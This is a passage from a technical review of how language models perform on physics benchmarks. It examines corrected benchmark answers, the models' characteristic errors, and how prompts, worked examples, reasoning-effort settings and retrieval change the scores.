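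Anthropic also had experts correct CritPt. According to Ansari and colleagues, the system card published with Claude Fable 5.1 describes corrections to 31 problem statements. Fable 5.1 averaged 88.4% on this version over 16 attempts at each problem. That is close to GPT-5.6 Sol's 87.5%, but the closeness may be partly luck, because Anthropic was testing its own model with a different grader and set of questions. Still, both teams, working separately, found that a leading model could solve most of the corrected benchmark.

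Ansari and colleagues also list corrections of other science benchmarks. In July 2025, the research organization FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam were likely wrong. The audit found defects in 43% of the text-only physics questions, though it looked only at those the model had failed. A later project, *HLE-Verified* (2026), reported that scores rose substantially after experts corrected the exam. The exam's authors have now made their own cleaned-up version, HLE-Diamond.

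SciCode, which tests whether models can program scientific calculations, had similar problems. *SciCode-Verified* (2026) also reported much higher scores after correction. Separately, Artificial Analysis found that its 60-second time limit was failing correct but slow programs, and raised it to 300 seconds in September 2026.

The audit did not cover PHYSICS, although two of the three people who directed the Yale-led project, Sous and Arman Cohan, co-wrote that benchmark.

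### Weak points in the review

On the four partly reviewed benchmarks, nobody checked the 252 questions on which the grader had accepted an answer. Some of those answers may be wrong. HLE-Physics includes multiple-choice questions, and a model guessing at random among five options would pick the stored answer at least once in five attempts 67% of the time. Some accepted answers may also match a faulty reference. Checking only for unfair rejections can only raise a score, so the corrected scores on these benchmarks are probably somewhat too high.

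The reviewers of the rejected questions could see the model's response and a preliminary review written by an AI system before choosing a label. A fluent derivation might persuade a tired reader that the reference answer is wrong, and a student with 30 cases to review has limited time to derive each answer from scratch.

Two people labelled 196 of the 250 questions and chose the same label for 140 of them, or 71%. A third review settled the other 56. Of these disagreements, 34 were about whether to blame the benchmark or the grader, and 22 were about whether the model was to blame. Even if all 22 were model errors, model errors would account for at most 34 of the 250 questions in these four benchmarks, or 14%, and the conclusion that most rejections were not the model's fault would stand.

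The procedure also biases comparisons between models in favor of GPT-5.6 Sol. Ansari and colleagues dropped defective questions from these four benchmarks only if GPT-5.6 Sol had failed them. If a wrong reference answer matched GPT-5.6 Sol's, the question stayed, and a rival that answered it correctly lost marks. GPT-5.6 Sol led Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on two of the four benchmarks before correction and on all four afterwards. It may be the best of the three, since it also finished first on CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, but small differences on the other four are weak evidence that one model is better.

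### Mistakes that were the model's own

After correction, GPT-5.6 Sol still gave fewer than two accepted answers in four attempts on 45 of the 462 remaining questions. Nineteen of those 45 were from HLE-Physics. Ansari and colleagues describe three patterns among these failures but don't say how many questions fit each.

In some cases the model answered a slightly different question. One problem asks for the sum of the symmetry factors of three Feynman diagrams. These factors correct for counting equivalent arrangements more than once. In all four attempts, the model found the right factors, 48, 16 and 128, but added their reciprocals, getting about 0.09 instead of 192. Physicists normally divide each diagram's contribution by its symmetry factor, so the model may have done the more familiar calculation. In a problem about sodium light passing through two slits, the model used a wavelength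 in all four attempts that solvers were told not to use.

The model also overlooked or mishandled cases that a question allowed. One CMT-Benchmark question includes a claim that a system of electrons on a lattice is superconducting, and the model accepted it every time. But the question allows the electrons' hopping rate between sites to be zero. Electrons can then still form pairs, but they can't move, so the system can't superconduct. The model had noticed this case but treated pairing as enough for superconductivity. In a CritPt challenge about how particles respond to light, it left out the complex phase of certain parameters, which can change the sign of the final result.

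The third pattern is applying a correct result where it doesn't hold. When a projectile explodes in flight, the centre of mass of the fragments continues along the original path, but only until the first fragment lands. The model applied this rule to the fragments' landing positions, although they could land at different times. In another problem, three of the four attempts included a minus sign copied from a paper on a related quantity. The paper is correct, but the sign doesn't belong in the calculation the problem required.

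These failures were on questions with a definite answer. The team also gave several open problems in theoretical physics to GPT-based agents of a kind that had succeeded on open mathematical conjectures. The agents made much less progress than in mathematics and did not fully solve any of the problems. Sous describes similar trouble in longer projects, where models forget established results, make inconsistent choices and struggle to identify a useful next step even when they know the techniques.

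## Instructions, worked demonstrations and reasoning effort

The same model can score differently on the same problems if the prompt changes. A format instruction affects whether the grader can find the final answer. A solved example may suggest a method. Asking for step-by-step working lets the model write down intermediate results, and asking for code lets a computer do the arithmetic. In 2023 these choices could raise or lower a model's score by more than ten points. Newer models usually work step by step without being asked, and solved examples seem to help them less or even lower their scores.

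### One problem, three prompts

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *SciBench*, illustrate the limits of prompting with a textbook problem about a black body, an ideal object whose radiation depends only on its temperature. The task is to find the ratio of its energy output at 450 nm (blue) to that at 700 nm (red) when its temperature T is 298 K. With λ₁ = 450 nm and λ₂ = 700 nm, Planck's law gives

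(λ₂/λ₁)⁵ × (e^(hc/λ₂kT) − 1) / (e^(hc/λ₁kT) − 1)

The first factor is 9.1 and the exponents are 69.0 and 107.3, so the ratio is about 9.1 × e^(−38.3), or 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁶. An experimenter could put the problem to a model in any of these ways:

| Prompt | Text |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Find the ratio of a black body's energy output at 450 nm to that at 700 nm, at 298 K. Put the final answer in a box. |
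| Chain of thought | The same text, then: Think step by step before answering. |
| Few-shot (one example) | Example: at what wavelength does a black body at 5,800 K radiate most strongly? By Wien's law, λ = (2.898 × 10⁻³ m·K)/(5,800 K) = 500 nm, so the boxed answer is 500 nm. Then the zero-shot text. |

The example in the last row uses Wien's law, which does not give the ratio, so it shows the model only how to present an answer. An example that worked out the same ratio for two other wavelengths would also supply the formula. Both prompts would appear as "few-shot" in a results table.

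When GPT-4 worked step by step, it wrote the right formula but miscalculated the ratio as 4.39 × 10⁻¹⁶. When the prompt also asked for a Python program, which removed the risk of an arithmetic slip, the model used a wrong formula, with λ₁ in the numerator instead of the denominator, and got about 4 × 10³³.

### What prompts did for the models of 2023

Wang, Hu and colleagues compared four kinds of prompt on text-only problems from ten college textbooks in physics, chemistry and mathematics. They chose the few-shot examples at random from the same textbook as the problem and accepted answers within 5% of the reference. The table gives results for all ten books, with results for the three physics books alone in brackets. Judging by the published percentages, the physics books account for 187 of the 583 problems.

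| Model | Zero-shot | Zero-shot, step by step | Few-shot, step by step | Few-shot, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 33.8% (21.9%) | 28.5% (19.8%) | 30.4% (18.7%) | 43.2% (29.4%) |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 41.0% (24.6%) | 42.4% (28.9%) | 39.5% (25.7%) | 28.5% (19.8%) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 9.6% (5.9%) | 12.2% (7.5%) | 12.0% (5.3%) | 19.9% (13.9%) |
| Claude 2 | 14.9% (9.6%) | 13.9% (6.4%) | 15.3% (9.1%) | 14.9% (11.2%) |
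| Llama-2-70B | 2.4% (0.5%) | 1.9% (0.5%) | 8.4% (4.8%) | 5.1% (4.3%) |

Asking GPT-4 to work step by step lowered its overall score by five points, a net loss of 31 problems, 19 of them from one physical chemistry textbook. In physics, the model solved 37 problems with the instruction and 41 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Python had larger effects. With few-shot examples, it raised the number of physics problems that GPT-4 solved from 35 to 55, but lowered GPT-4-Turbo's from 48 to 37. Wang, Hu and colleagues suggest that the newer model may have become worse at understanding programs.

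A later experiment makes that explanation unlikely. *Physics Reasoner* (Pang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) used the same three physics textbooks, random examples and 5% tolerance. GPT-4-Turbo averaged 34.4% with step-by-step examples and 47.1% with code. The set-ups must have differed in some other way too, because the model scored 50.7% on the first-year textbook even without code, against 23.3% in SciBench. The model version, prompt details or grading may have changed. Whatever the reason, SciBench's result for GPT-4-Turbo is poor evidence that code harms a strong model.

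Wang, Hu and colleagues also had four of the weaker models translate their solutions into Wolfram Language, a system for scientific computing. This lowered Claude 2's score by 6.7 points and Llama-2-70B's by 6.2 compared with step-by-step prompts. They suspect the models made syntax errors in the less familiar language.

Wang, Hu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 label its own wrong answers by the missing skill to see which skills each prompt affected. People checked the labels. With step-by-step prompting, the share of calculation errors fell from 29.0% to 13.6%, while the share of causal reasoning failures rose from 18.3% to 32.2%. The researchers conclude that a prompt can improve one skill and weaken another. But GPT-3.5 got almost nine problems in ten wrong with either prompt, so many solutions with better arithmetic may have failed for another reason and been labelled with that instead.

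### Self-review and expert personas

Feng and colleagues tested self-review on PHYSICS by giving the four best models either the ordinary step-by-step prompt or a self-reflection prompt. With the self-reflection prompt, the model answers the problem, then receives its answer back with an instruction to look for mistakes and submit a revised version. The paper reports gains from self-review but shows their size only in a chart.

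The cause of the gain is uncertain because the self-reflection prompt also opens by calling the model an AI expert in advanced physics questions, and the ordinary prompt does not. Testing the expert persona without the review, and the review without the persona, would separate their effects. The London study of hand-marked solutions doesn't measure the effect of a persona on physics accuracy either, because it gave every model the same top-student persona.

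An example from Feng and colleagues shows both what a review could fix and how a faulty reference answer could hide the improvement. The problem asks for the relativistic correction to the ground-state energy of a harmonic oscillator. To the required order, kinetic energy is p²/2m − p⁴/8m³c², so the correction is −⟨p⁴⟩/8m³c², where ⟨p⁴⟩ is the average of p⁴ over the ground state. That average is ¾(ħmω)², which gives a correction of −(3/32)(ħω)²/mc².

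GPT-4o assumed that the average of p⁴ was the square of the average of p², and got a coefficient of −1/8. A careful review could catch that mistake. However, the reference solution gives −15/32, five times the correct value of −3/32, even though the paper's comment on the error gives the right average. A model that corrected its answer would therefore still be marked wrong.

### Demonstrations and reasoning models

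Few-shot prompts became standard before developers trained models to reason at length. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1* that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades" their reasoning model's performance, but they give no figures to support this. They recommend describing the problem directly and stating the required output format.

In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled test on five small open reasoning models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. The questions came from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions, 86 of them on physics and the rest on chemistry and biology. For each question, a search program picked the most closely related solved problems from a collection of 114,000.

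Every model did worse with demonstrations on both tests. One demonstration lowered accuracy by about 1 to 5 points on GPQA Diamond and 6 to 16 on AIME. Three demonstrations lowered it by 4 to 8 points on GPQA Diamond and by up to 35 on AIME. A one-point drop on GPQA Diamond is only two questions, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop in every model.

Wang, Liang and colleagues argue that models copy steps from problems that only look similar, but their main example is unconvincing because the step in question is correct. A model was shown a problem about the digits 1 to 8, then asked a different one: to find arrangements of those digits that are divisible by 22. It concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must each add up to 18, as two groups of digits did in the first problem. The digits total 36, and no other split satisfies the rule for divisibility by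 11.

In another experiment, which gives better evidence, they let the model write its reasoning with one demonstration in the prompt, then removed the demonstration before it wrote the final answer. Accuracy was higher than when the demonstration stayed, but still below the zero-shot level. So the demonstration seems to lower accuracy partly by affecting how the model turns its reasoning into an answer.

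To make demonstrations useful, the researchers also had the model compare the solved problem with the new one, note which strategies carry over, and then solve the new problem without seeing the demonstration. On GPQA Diamond, this method raised o1-mini's score by 1.7 points over its zero-shot score. With an extra round of self-correction, it raised a seven-billion-parameter model's score by 4.8 points. These results don't separate physics from the other sciences, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier.

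Demonstrations can still help a reasoning model when they convey something it can't work out for itself. *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's accuracy at sorting product reviews into five levels of satisfaction rose from 76.8% with no examples to 91.3% with 30, so the warning in *DeepSeek-R1* does not hold for this task. The examples probably showed where the people who labelled the reviews drew the line between neighbouring levels. The closest equivalent in physics is an unstated convention, such as the sign of work or the expected units.

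### Did the example teach format or physics?

If examples raise a model's physics score, they may have taught it some physics or only shown it how to write answers that the grader can read. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, separated these effects in mathematics, using school word problems and high-school competition problems.

The researchers first found a flaw in widely used grading software for the word problems. The prompt told models to put the answer in a box, but the software treated the last number in the response as the answer. Few-shot examples led models to end with the answer, so the software extracted it correctly more often. When the researchers changed the software to read the box, the zero-shot scores rose above the few-shot ones.

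They also hid parts of the examples while using the original grading. Replacing the questions and solutions with "xxx" but keeping the phrase "So the answer is" preserved some of the benefit. Hiding that phrase as well brought scores back to the zero-shot level, so the masked examples had presumably helped by showing the model how to end its response.

With the corrected grading, examples gave the stronger models little or no benefit, but they clearly helped some weak or older ones, such as Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B. Since format no longer affected the marks, the examples must have improved those models' reasoning.

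A similar experiment in physics would compare four prompts:

- no examples, but a clear format instruction;
- examples from an unrelated subject in the required format;
- relevant examples with the working hidden and the final line left in;
- complete relevant examples.

The experimenter would grade every response twice, once with the usual program and once with a person who accepts any clear answer. If a gain appears even with unrelated examples and disappears when the person grades, it comes from format. If only complete, relevant examples help, and the gain remains when the person grades, the model learned some physics from them. In the black-body problem, an example using Wien's law would test the format explanation, and one calculating a similar ratio would test the physics explanation.

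None of the physics comparisons above included these controls. With worked examples in the prompt, Llama-2-70B solved nine of SciBench's physics problems instead of one. The examples came from the same textbook as the problem being solved and also showed the answer format, so either could explain the gain.

The average can also stay the same while many individual answers change. On the word problems, Llama-3.1-8B made 183 errors without examples and 182 with eight, but only 91 questions were wrong both times. On a benchmark with few problems, a harmless change of prompt could therefore shift the score by several points.

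### The same questions, 100 times each

In *Prompting Science Report 1*, from the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, neither of which is a reasoning model. They asked each model every GPQA Diamond question 100 times under each of four prompts, then counted the questions it answered correctly in all 100 attempts, in at least 90, and in at least 51.

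The baseline prompt specified how to phrase the answer. With it, GPT-4o answered about 30% of the questions correctly in all 100 attempts and about 47% in at least 51. Without the format instruction, the share answered correctly in all 100 attempts fell by 8.6 percentage points for GPT-4o (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 13.6) and by 12.1 points for GPT-4o mini, while the share answered correctly in at least 51 barely changed. The instruction therefore mainly made the models more consistent on questions they already usually got right. Some of this effect may come from the grading, since a program can more easily misread an answer with no fixed form.

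Meincke and colleagues are too harsh when they say that, by the strictest standard, neither model did significantly better than guessing. They compare the models with a score of 25%, which a guesser would get only by picking one of the four options at random for each question and repeating it in all 100 attempts. A model that guessed afresh each time would almost never be right all 100 times, as this standard requires.

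Two other prompts opened with "Please answer the following question" or "I order you to answer the following question". Averaged over all the questions, GPT-4o was about equally accurate with both. On individual questions, however, its accuracy differed by up to 63 points, and the polite prompt did better on some and worse on others. Differences that large are not sampling noise, but they don't show that the model responds to politeness as such, because another small change in wording might have had the same effect. As in the tests of demonstrations, the published results don't separate physics from the other subjects.

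### Reasoning effort

For reasoning models, the effort setting has largely replaced the request to think step by step. Wang, Liang and colleagues note that OpenAI advises against chain-of-thought prompts for its o-series models. Higher effort settings often, but not always, improve physics results.

In November 2026, *CaveBench* compared low and high reasoning effort on 200 physics questions with images, each requiring six steps. OpenAI's Sol got all six steps right on 59.5% of the questions at low effort and 74.0% at high effort. Google's Gemini fell from 15.5% to 8.0%. The paper suggests that more reasoning can draw a model's attention to details that it then misreads. Another possible cause is the cap on output length, which stayed the same when effort increased. Results for individual types of apparatus are much less certain because they are based on few questions. For example, Sol answered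 seven of the ten questions about stress patterns in a loaded transparent material correctly at low effort and five at high effort.

The small gain that Artificial Analysis measured for Claude Fable 5.2 on CritPt was between two high effort settings. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), which tests agents that carry out experiments and report numerical ranges, found a larger effect at lower settings. Its interval score penalizes ranges that are too wide or miss the true value. On 38 tasks that apparently required the agent to correct a mistaken physical model, Claude Fable 5.2's score was 5.5 times worse at medium effort than at its default setting, and 12 times worse at low effort. Its ranges still contained the true value 85% of the time at medium effort and 80% at low, so its accuracy did not fall in proportion to its score.

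Extra reasoning effort may not help if the model relies on a remembered value instead of working one out. *SimulCost* (2026) had GPT-5 choose settings for physics simulations and found that effort made no significant difference overall. For the CFL number, which limits how far a signal may travel across the simulation's grid in one time step, GPT-5 chose 0.4 at minimal effort and 0.3 at high effort. It gave similar justifications both times and no derivation.

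A model can also fail questions at higher effort that it solved at lower effort. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, gave eight models four attempts at each GPQA Diamond question and counted it as solved if any attempt was correct. When effort was raised from low to medium, Inkling, an open model from Thinking Machines Lab, solved 21 new questions but failed five that it had solved at low effort, a net gain of 16. The extra reasoning did not necessarily cause these failures, since some of the successes at low effort may have been lucky guesses.

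On tasks that a model solved at every effort setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. Sun and colleagues recommend starting at the lowest setting and raising it only after a check shows that the answer is wrong. In their tests, this matched or beat always using the highest setting for every model and benchmark. However, the comparison favours their method because the model gets another attempt after each failure, but only one attempt at the fixed setting.

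The method also requires a way to recognize a wrong answer. The experimenters had the benchmark's checks, but someone with a new physics problem may be able to test only units, limiting cases and rough size. In the black-body problem, a rough estimate would rule out GPT-4's answer of 4 × 10³³ but probably not 4.39 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is about twice the correct value.

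## Retrieved problems, solutions and formulas

Most few-shot prompts use fixed or randomly chosen examples. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) instead searches a collection of texts for those most closely related to each new problem and adds them to the prompt. In published physics tests, RAG has mostly helped small or older models, and retrieving solved problems that only look similar to the new one has sometimes lowered scores.

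### From question to prompt

Retrieval takes four steps:

1. Someone builds a store of texts, such as solved problems, formulas or textbook pages, and splits long documents into short pieces.
2. A program called a retriever scores every piece by how closely it matches the question.
3. The retriever picks the k pieces with the highest scores, often two to five.
4. Another program puts these pieces into the prompt with the question, and the model answers.

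BM25, a long-established method, scores each stored text by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight. In one common version, a word that appears in n of the N stored texts has the weight ln[1 + (N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5)]. In a store of 2,662 texts, a word found in 10 has a weight of 5.5, and one found in 1,000 has a weight of 1.0. Each repeat of a word adds less to the score than the one before, and a long text scores lower than a short one with the same matches.

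Other retrievers use embeddings. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The score is usually the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v, which is u·v/(|u||v|). Real vectors have hundreds of entries, but in an example with two, a question at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.96 against a stored text at (0.6, 0.8) and 0 against one at (−0.6, 0.8). Embeddings can match "a ball is thrown" with "a projectile is fired", though they share no informative words.

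Neither method checks whether two problems are solved with the same physics. Suppose the problem is to find the launch speed v of a ball that leaves the ground at an angle θ, bounces elastically off a vertical wall a distance L away, and lands where it started. The bounce only reverses the horizontal motion, so the range formula still applies, with a total horizontal distance of 2L. It gives 2L = v² sin 2θ/g, or v = √(2gL/sin 2θ). A derivation of the range formula would be the most useful text to retrieve, even if it mentions a cannon and no wall. A problem about the force of a ball on a wall might score higher and be no help.

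### Past olympiad problems as a store

The ball-and-wall question comes from PhoPile, a benchmark that Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Olympic-Level Physics Problem Solving*. Students often prepare for competitions by studying past exams, and the researchers wanted to know whether past exams would also help models. PhoPile has 390 test questions from physics olympiads held between 2019 and 2021, and a store of 2,662 earlier questions with their answers. The paper appeared in October 2025 but tested models from before 2025.

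The standard prompt contained two retrieved questions with their reference answers, followed by the new question. It included instructions to give a final answer and not to use the conditions in the examples. The model answered the parts of a multi-part problem in order, with a fresh search for each part and its own earlier answers in the prompt. GPT-4 marked each answer out of 10, and the table shows the share that got full marks.

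| Model | No retrieval | General embeddings | BM25 | Dragon+ | Contriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath | 4.1% | 2.1% | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.0% | 8.7% | 8.2% | 10.0% | 7.7% |
| Llama-3-70B | 10.5% | 5.4% | 19.1% | 13.6% | 10.3% |
| Gemini-Pro | 17.2% | 16.2% | 15.9% | 16.4% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4 | 26.4% | 24.1% | 25.2% | 25.7% | 25.2% |

Dragon+ and Contriever are embedding models built for search. Retrieval lowered the score in 14 of the 20 comparisons, and no retriever was best for all the models. GPT-4, the strongest model, did worse with every retriever, but answered only three to nine fewer questions correctly. Gemini-Pro answered 52 more questions correctly with Contriever and three to five fewer with each of the others.

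More examples did not help GPT-4. Its average score over the four retrievers was 26.2% with one example, 25.0% with two and 23.9% with three. GPT-3.5 showed no clear trend, but it scored only 0.8% with one example from Contriever. Zheng and colleagues suggest that Contriever's top example misled the model, but a fault in the GPT-3.5 run is more likely, because GPT-4 should have received the same examples and got its highest score, 29.0%, with them.

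The effect of retrieval on average marks also depended on difficulty. Retrieval made almost no difference to GPT-4 on easy questions, but lowered its average on the hardest ones from 4.9 to between 4.2 and 4.6. GPT-3.5 fell from 9.4 to about 6.5 on easy questions and rose from 1.2 to about 2.5 on the hardest. Without retrieval, GPT-3.5 had outscored GPT-4 on the easy questions, which raises the possibility that its own results influenced which questions counted as easy. If so, its scores would have moved towards the middle on any second attempt, even without retrieval.

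To limit the harm from bad examples, the researchers added a step in which GPT-4 compared a model's answers with and without retrieval and chose the better one. GPT-4's own score rose to between 27.0% and 28.5%, slightly above its score without retrieval. But this procedure gives the model two attempts, so a fair comparison would have GPT-4 choose between two answers written without retrieval. GPT-4 may also have contributed its own knowledge of physics when it chose between a weaker model's answers.

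GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that reads images, scored 21.8% on questions with figures without retrieval. It scored 30.1% with examples chosen by CLIP, a model that embeds both text and images, and 15.5% with examples chosen by ALIGN, another such model. The scores may come from different sets of questions, because 30.1% and 15.5% each correspond to a whole number of questions out of 103, but 21.8% does not.

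### An unreliable grader and inconsistent tables

Three instructors who train students for the International Physics Olympiad also marked a set of answers out of ten. GPT-4's mark equalled their average in 37% of cases and was within one mark of it in 49%, two in 73% and three in 87%. The 37% slightly understates the agreement, because an average of three marks is often a fraction, which a whole-number mark can't match. But in 13% of cases GPT-4's mark differed from the average by more than three.

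A question counted as solved only if GPT-4 gave the answer a perfect mark, so a disagreement of one mark could change the result. A difference of a few questions between two retrievers is therefore weak evidence that one is better. The marking rules also conflict, because GPT-4 was prompted to award full marks for a correct final answer, while the researchers' guide to expected marks gives zero to a wrong solution with a correct final answer.

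The published results contain several other irregularities:

- The paper says that the text-only test has 267 questions, but most of its percentages fit 390.
- DeepSeekMath scored 4.1% without retrieval and 2.1% with general embeddings. Choosing between those two sets of answers could give at most 6.2%, but the table reports 17.0%.
- Llama-3-70B has identical results after the choosing step for general embeddings and for BM25, so one entry is probably a copying error.
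- Mathstral, a small model, has an average mark of 9.28 out of 10 with BM25 but full marks on only 29% of questions. Its other answers would have to average about 9.
- The store's US olympiad problems run to 2019, the first year of the test questions, although the paper describes the store as ending before 2019.

The paper also credits fine-tuning (further training on the stored problems) with raising four small models' scores by factors of 5 to 17. However, the table labels both the low and the high scores as coming from the fine-tuned models. If those labels are correct, retrieval raised Mistral-7B's score from 1.5% to as much as 25.3%. The low scores may instead come from the models before fine-tuning, in which case the table doesn't show how much of each gain came from training and how much from retrieval.

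The same caution applies to Gemini-Pro's 30.5%, which is at least as likely to reflect an error in the table as a real gain of 13 points. With Contriever, its number of perfect answers rose from 67 to 119, but its average mark fell from 5.30 to 5.19, which could happen only if its other answers became much worse. When GPT-4 chose between the two sets of answers, the score dropped back to 19.7%.

### Why a similar problem can mislead

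Zheng and colleagues give three reasons why retrieved problems made answers worse. The retriever may pick a problem with similar wording but different physics. The model may copy the format of a retrieved answer, for example by giving guidance instead of a result. Or it may treat conditions from a retrieved problem as part of the new one. All three are plausible, but the paper's examples, all from GPT-3.5, support some better than others.

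One problem was to find the torque that an electric field E exerts on a dipole, a pair of opposite charges, and the power that the field delivers. The retriever found one problem about a mass spectrometer and another about a device for measuring the atmosphere's electric field. Both involve charges and fields, but neither involves a dipole. Without these examples, GPT-3.5 correctly gave the size of the torque as p₀E sin θ, where p₀ is the dipole moment. With them, it wrote p₀E cos θ, and its mark fell from 9 to 4. The examples were useless, but nothing in them suggests the cosine, so the error could also be due to chance.

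The ball-and-wall question is a poor example of copied format. With retrieval, GPT-3.5 set up equations, said they could be solved for v, and stopped. The two retrieved projectile problems had direct answers, (tan θ)/4 and 76°, so the model did not copy the unfinished answer from them. Its answer without retrieval was also wrong, by a factor of √2.

The example of borrowed conditions is even weaker. The task is to find the amplitude of the temperature oscillations in a sound wave, in terms of the average temperature T₀, the adiabatic constant γ (the ratio of the gas's two heat capacities), and the wave's a, k and x. The paper says the model listed conditions absent from the question, but every symbol it listed appears there. The printed reference answer repeats the model's response almost word for word. Its formula, −γT₀a sin(kx), has units of temperature times length, not temperature, so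 it can't be right. For a gas displacement of a sin(kx) cos(ωt), the amplitude is (γ − 1)akT₀ cos(kx). The response without retrieval got 6 marks although it contained no formula for the amplitude, further evidence that the grader was unreliable.

A case from the study of retrieved demonstrations by Wang, Liang and colleagues shows borrowing more clearly. The task was to find ways to choose chairs in a row so that no chosen chair has two chosen neighbours, which rules out three chosen chairs together but allows two. The retrieved problem ruled out adjacent pairs, and the model solved the new problem as if the same rule applied. The retrieved solution also contained a useful method, listing the forbidden patterns, but the model did not adapt it.

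Stored problems with answers but no working carry another risk, because a model may look for a pattern in the numbers instead of using the relevant law. Jang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-5.2 in *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs*. In one task, the model receives temperature readings from a cooling object and must predict when the object will reach a given temperature. The researchers supplied ten examples without working, all generated by the same law as the new problem. The model can use Newton's law of cooling or estimate the time from the examples.

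Across 12 physics tasks with 50 trials each, the share of responses that relied on the law alone fell from 99.8% to 93.8% when examples were added, but accuracy hardly changed (85.0% without examples and 85.2% with them). In economics, accuracy fell from 88.3% to 72.7%. The physics result is reassuring for strong models, but the test was easier than real retrieval because every example obeyed the right law, which isn't guaranteed for retrieved examples.

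### Formulas instead of solved problems

Retrieving formulas avoids borrowing conditions from another problem, because a general law doesn't include that problem's numbers. Physics Reasoner, a 2024 method by Pang and colleagues, used a store of 122 formulas. They collected 1,124 from SciBench's three physics textbooks, then removed repetitions, intermediate steps and results specific to one problem. Each entry describes the formula and defines its symbols.

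The language model retrieves formulas itself, without similarity scores. It first writes the known quantities as Python code and reviews them against a checklist, which includes converting units and separating vectors from scalars. It then picks the relevant fields of physics, selects formulas from them, and completes the program. A second checklist covers errors such as confusing constants or printing the answer in the wrong unit. A computer then runs the program.

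This method raised GPT-4-Turbo's average over the three textbooks from 47.1% with ordinary code prompts to 53.0%, GPT-3.5's from 18.3% to 29.1%, and Llama-3-70B's from 31.5% to 35.4%. To find out which parts of the method mattered, Pang and colleagues removed them one at a time and tested GPT-3.5 on the 73 first-year problems. The model scored 28.8% with code alone and 30.1% with the formulas added, a gain of one problem. The first checklist raised the score to 35.2% and the second to 38.4%. At least on those problems, most of the improvement came from the checklists.

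The checklists also led to fewer right answers being made wrong than a general request to improve an answer did. On the same textbook, the general request led GPT-4-Turbo to correct 8.7% of its wrong answers but change 26.0% of its right answers to wrong ones. With the checklists, it corrected 16.7% of its wrong answers and made 3.9% of its right ones wrong. However, the researchers designed the checklists around errors they had observed, including errors on this textbook, so the gains may be smaller on other material.

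A formula store can contain mistakes too. The paper's sample entry is Kepler's third law, T² = 4π²a³/(GM), where M is the mass of the central body, but the entry writes the fraction as "4 * pi ** 2 / G * M". Python evaluates this by dividing by G and then multiplying by M, which puts the mass in the numerator. A model that could already state the law correctly might fix the error, but one that needed the store would be more likely to copy it.

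Jaiswal, Jain and colleagues (July 2026) isolate the effect of formulas better in *Reason, Reward, Refine*, because their store held only formulas and constants, with no worked examples. They split it into 500-character pieces and gave each model the three with the highest cosine similarity to the question. The models were small, with one to four billion parameters, and most of the questions were multiple-choice.

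| Model | Average without retrieval | Average with formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32.5% | 41.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.8% | 51.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 46.1% | 53.3% |
| Phi 3.5 Mini 3.8B | 50.5% | 54.3% |

Jaiswal and colleagues' conclusion that retrieval helped less on the two harder benchmarks of the five holds only for the two smallest models, whose average gains there were about half as large as on the easier three. The other two models gained more on the harder benchmarks. Phi gained about seven points there and two on the easier ones, where it already answered more questions correctly without retrieval.

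These results are consistent with those from EngiBench, where supplied formulas helped a small model much more than Gemini 2.5 Flash. They don't show that retrieving formulas works better than retrieving solved problems, because none of these studies tested the same model on the same questions with both kinds of store.

### Web pages, textbooks and course notes

In their experiment on PHYSICS, Feng and colleagues had the models search Google with queries they wrote themselves. All four models improved, though the paper shows the gains only in a chart. The researchers wanted to supply professional knowledge that the models lacked, but the problems came from textbooks and public websites, so a search might return the problem with its solution. The paper's account of the experiment mentions no filter to prevent this, so we can't tell whether the models improved by gaining knowledge or by finding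 the answers. Agents that search repeatedly as they work raise the same concern.

Few studies compare the same 2025 or 2026 model with and without retrieval on physics or engineering calculations. The most direct comparison is in *A Multi-Agent System for Motor Design Optimization via an FEA-AI Hybrid Approach* (2026), which uses a textbook on electric motors as the retrieval source. Its 90 questions are divided equally among calculations, concepts, and values that appear only in particular worked examples in the book.

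With retrieval, OpenAI's small open model GPT-oss 20B rose from 43% to 77% on the calculation questions (from 13 to 23 out of 30) and from 47% to 80% on the concept questions. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash started high on the calculations and still gained. Llama-3 8B gained little on them because it couldn't carry out the arithmetic even with the right formula. The test favours retrieval because every question came from the book the retriever searched, whereas an engineer with a new design problem may not have a book that contains the answer. The questions about values in worked examples mainly test whether the retriever finds the right page.

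A single search based on the original question may miss text that a solver needs later. *AITEE* (2025) describes a circuit tutor of the same name whose basic version splits a course script into 400-token pieces and retrieves the three closest to the question. But a solver often simplifies a mixed circuit until only a series circuit remains, and then needs text about series circuits. *AITEE* therefore also tests more advanced methods, including one that combines RAPTOR, which adds summaries at several levels of detail, with RAG-Fusion, which searches with several versions of the question. The models solved more of the complex circuits with these methods.

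Evidence from conceptual questions is more favourable to retrieval but less relevant to problem solving. *Build AI Assistants using Large Language Models and Agents* (2025) reports that retrieval from a biomechanics knowledge base made three open models more accurate and consistent on such questions. The models were two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models and a 70-billion-parameter Llama, all older than the leading models of 2025.

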